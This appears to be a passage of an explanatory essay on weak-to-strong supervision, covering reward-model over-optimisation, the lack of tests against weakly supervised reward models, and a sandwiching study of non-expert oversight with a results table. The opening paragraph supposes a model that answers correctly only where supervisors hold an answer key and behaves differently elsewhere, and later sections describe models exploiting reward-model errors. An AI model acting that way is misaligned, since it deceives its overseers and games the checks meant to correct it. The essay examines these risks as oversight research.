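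The assumption applies to models straight after pretraining, and is less likely to hold for a model that reinforcement learning has trained to pursue goals over many steps. Such a model could answer correctly wherever supervisors have an answer key, behave differently elsewhere, and still get a high PGR. This possibility makes the results only uncertain for today's small students, but could make them far too optimistic for future systems. An uncooperative model would have more opportunity to misbehave in open-ended work, because so much of that work goes unchecked.

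### Training another model against the reward model

Training another model against a reward model can expose errors that an ordinary accuracy test misses. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains something that wrongly earns it the top score. This hardly affects the reward model's accuracy on ordinary data. But if another model writes a set of responses and submits the highest-scoring one, its chance of finding such an error rises from about 1 per cent with 10 responses to 63 per cent with 1,000. Reinforcement learning finds these errors more efficiently, because it makes whatever earned a high score more common in later responses.

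According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model's score typically keeps rising during training while the quality of the responses eventually falls. In an experiment cited in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training against an imperfect reward model could eventually lower scores from a better one. A reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of this decline. According to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), accuracy correlates only weakly with the performance of the model trained on the rewards, and reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different results.

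Two searches, which were not exhaustive, found no experiment that used reinforcement learning against a weakly supervised reward model. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) does propose a way to limit the effect of weak data, in which a weak model picks out the most important tokens in the training data and the strong model trains only on those.

The closest evidence is mixed. In the label-repair study, training a model directly on weak comparisons could lead it to exploit the supervisor's errors. The assistant that Anthropic trained without human labels continued to perform well under reinforcement learning, but this was measured only with Anthropic's own reward models.

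The plan Burns and colleagues outline assumes either that a little optimisation will be enough or that the elicited judgement will be robust to more. Until someone tests this, a high PGR on chat preferences is too optimistic a guide to how well the finished assistant would behave. A fair test would take two reward models of equal accuracy, one trained on weak labels and one on correct labels, train another model against each, and compare how soon the reward models fail.

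This objection matters most for open-ended work. If a program can check a maths answer, developers can reward correct answers directly and may not need a reward model. They usually can't do this for advice or essays, where there are also an enormous number of possible responses, and so of ways to trick the reward model.

### Putting people in the supervisor's place

Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest models. A search found no studies that trained a strong model on labels from people who knew less than it did. The hurried people in the label-repair experiment come closest, but being short of time is different from being unable to understand the work.

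Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, study the related problem of how someone with no software training can get a strong model to plan the right website. They use a design called sandwiching, which places the model between a non-expert, who directs it, and an expert, who judges the result but does not help produce it.

Their system divides the project into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options for each. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". Each answer changes the later questions, and at the end the model writes a document setting out what the website should do. The table shows the percentage of the user's true requirements that the document met, averaged over 37 projects.

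| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4 | 35.9 | 55.4 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54 per cent is Gemini's gain with structured questions over free conversation. The gain over the coding tool was 19 per cent for Gemini and under 4 per cent for Claude. A language model played both the user and the expert judge in this test. People who scored finished websites also gave higher marks to those built from structured questions.

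The simulated users had the true requirements in their instructions. They only had trouble expressing what they wanted, whereas a weak supervisor of difficult research might also be mistaken about it. The test also examined better questioning rather than a student's ability to learn from flawed labels, although Zhou and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on user feedback can improve the questioning too.

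Still, the study shows that a person can admit ignorance, ask for a harder decision to be broken into easier ones, and change their mind after seeing the options, none of which a small model's labels capture. In this respect, experiments in which a small model labels thousands of examples without help may underestimate how well people can supervise. The advantage should be greatest on open-ended projects, which contain many small decisions that an ordinary person can make, but it disappears when nobody involved understands the crucial decision.
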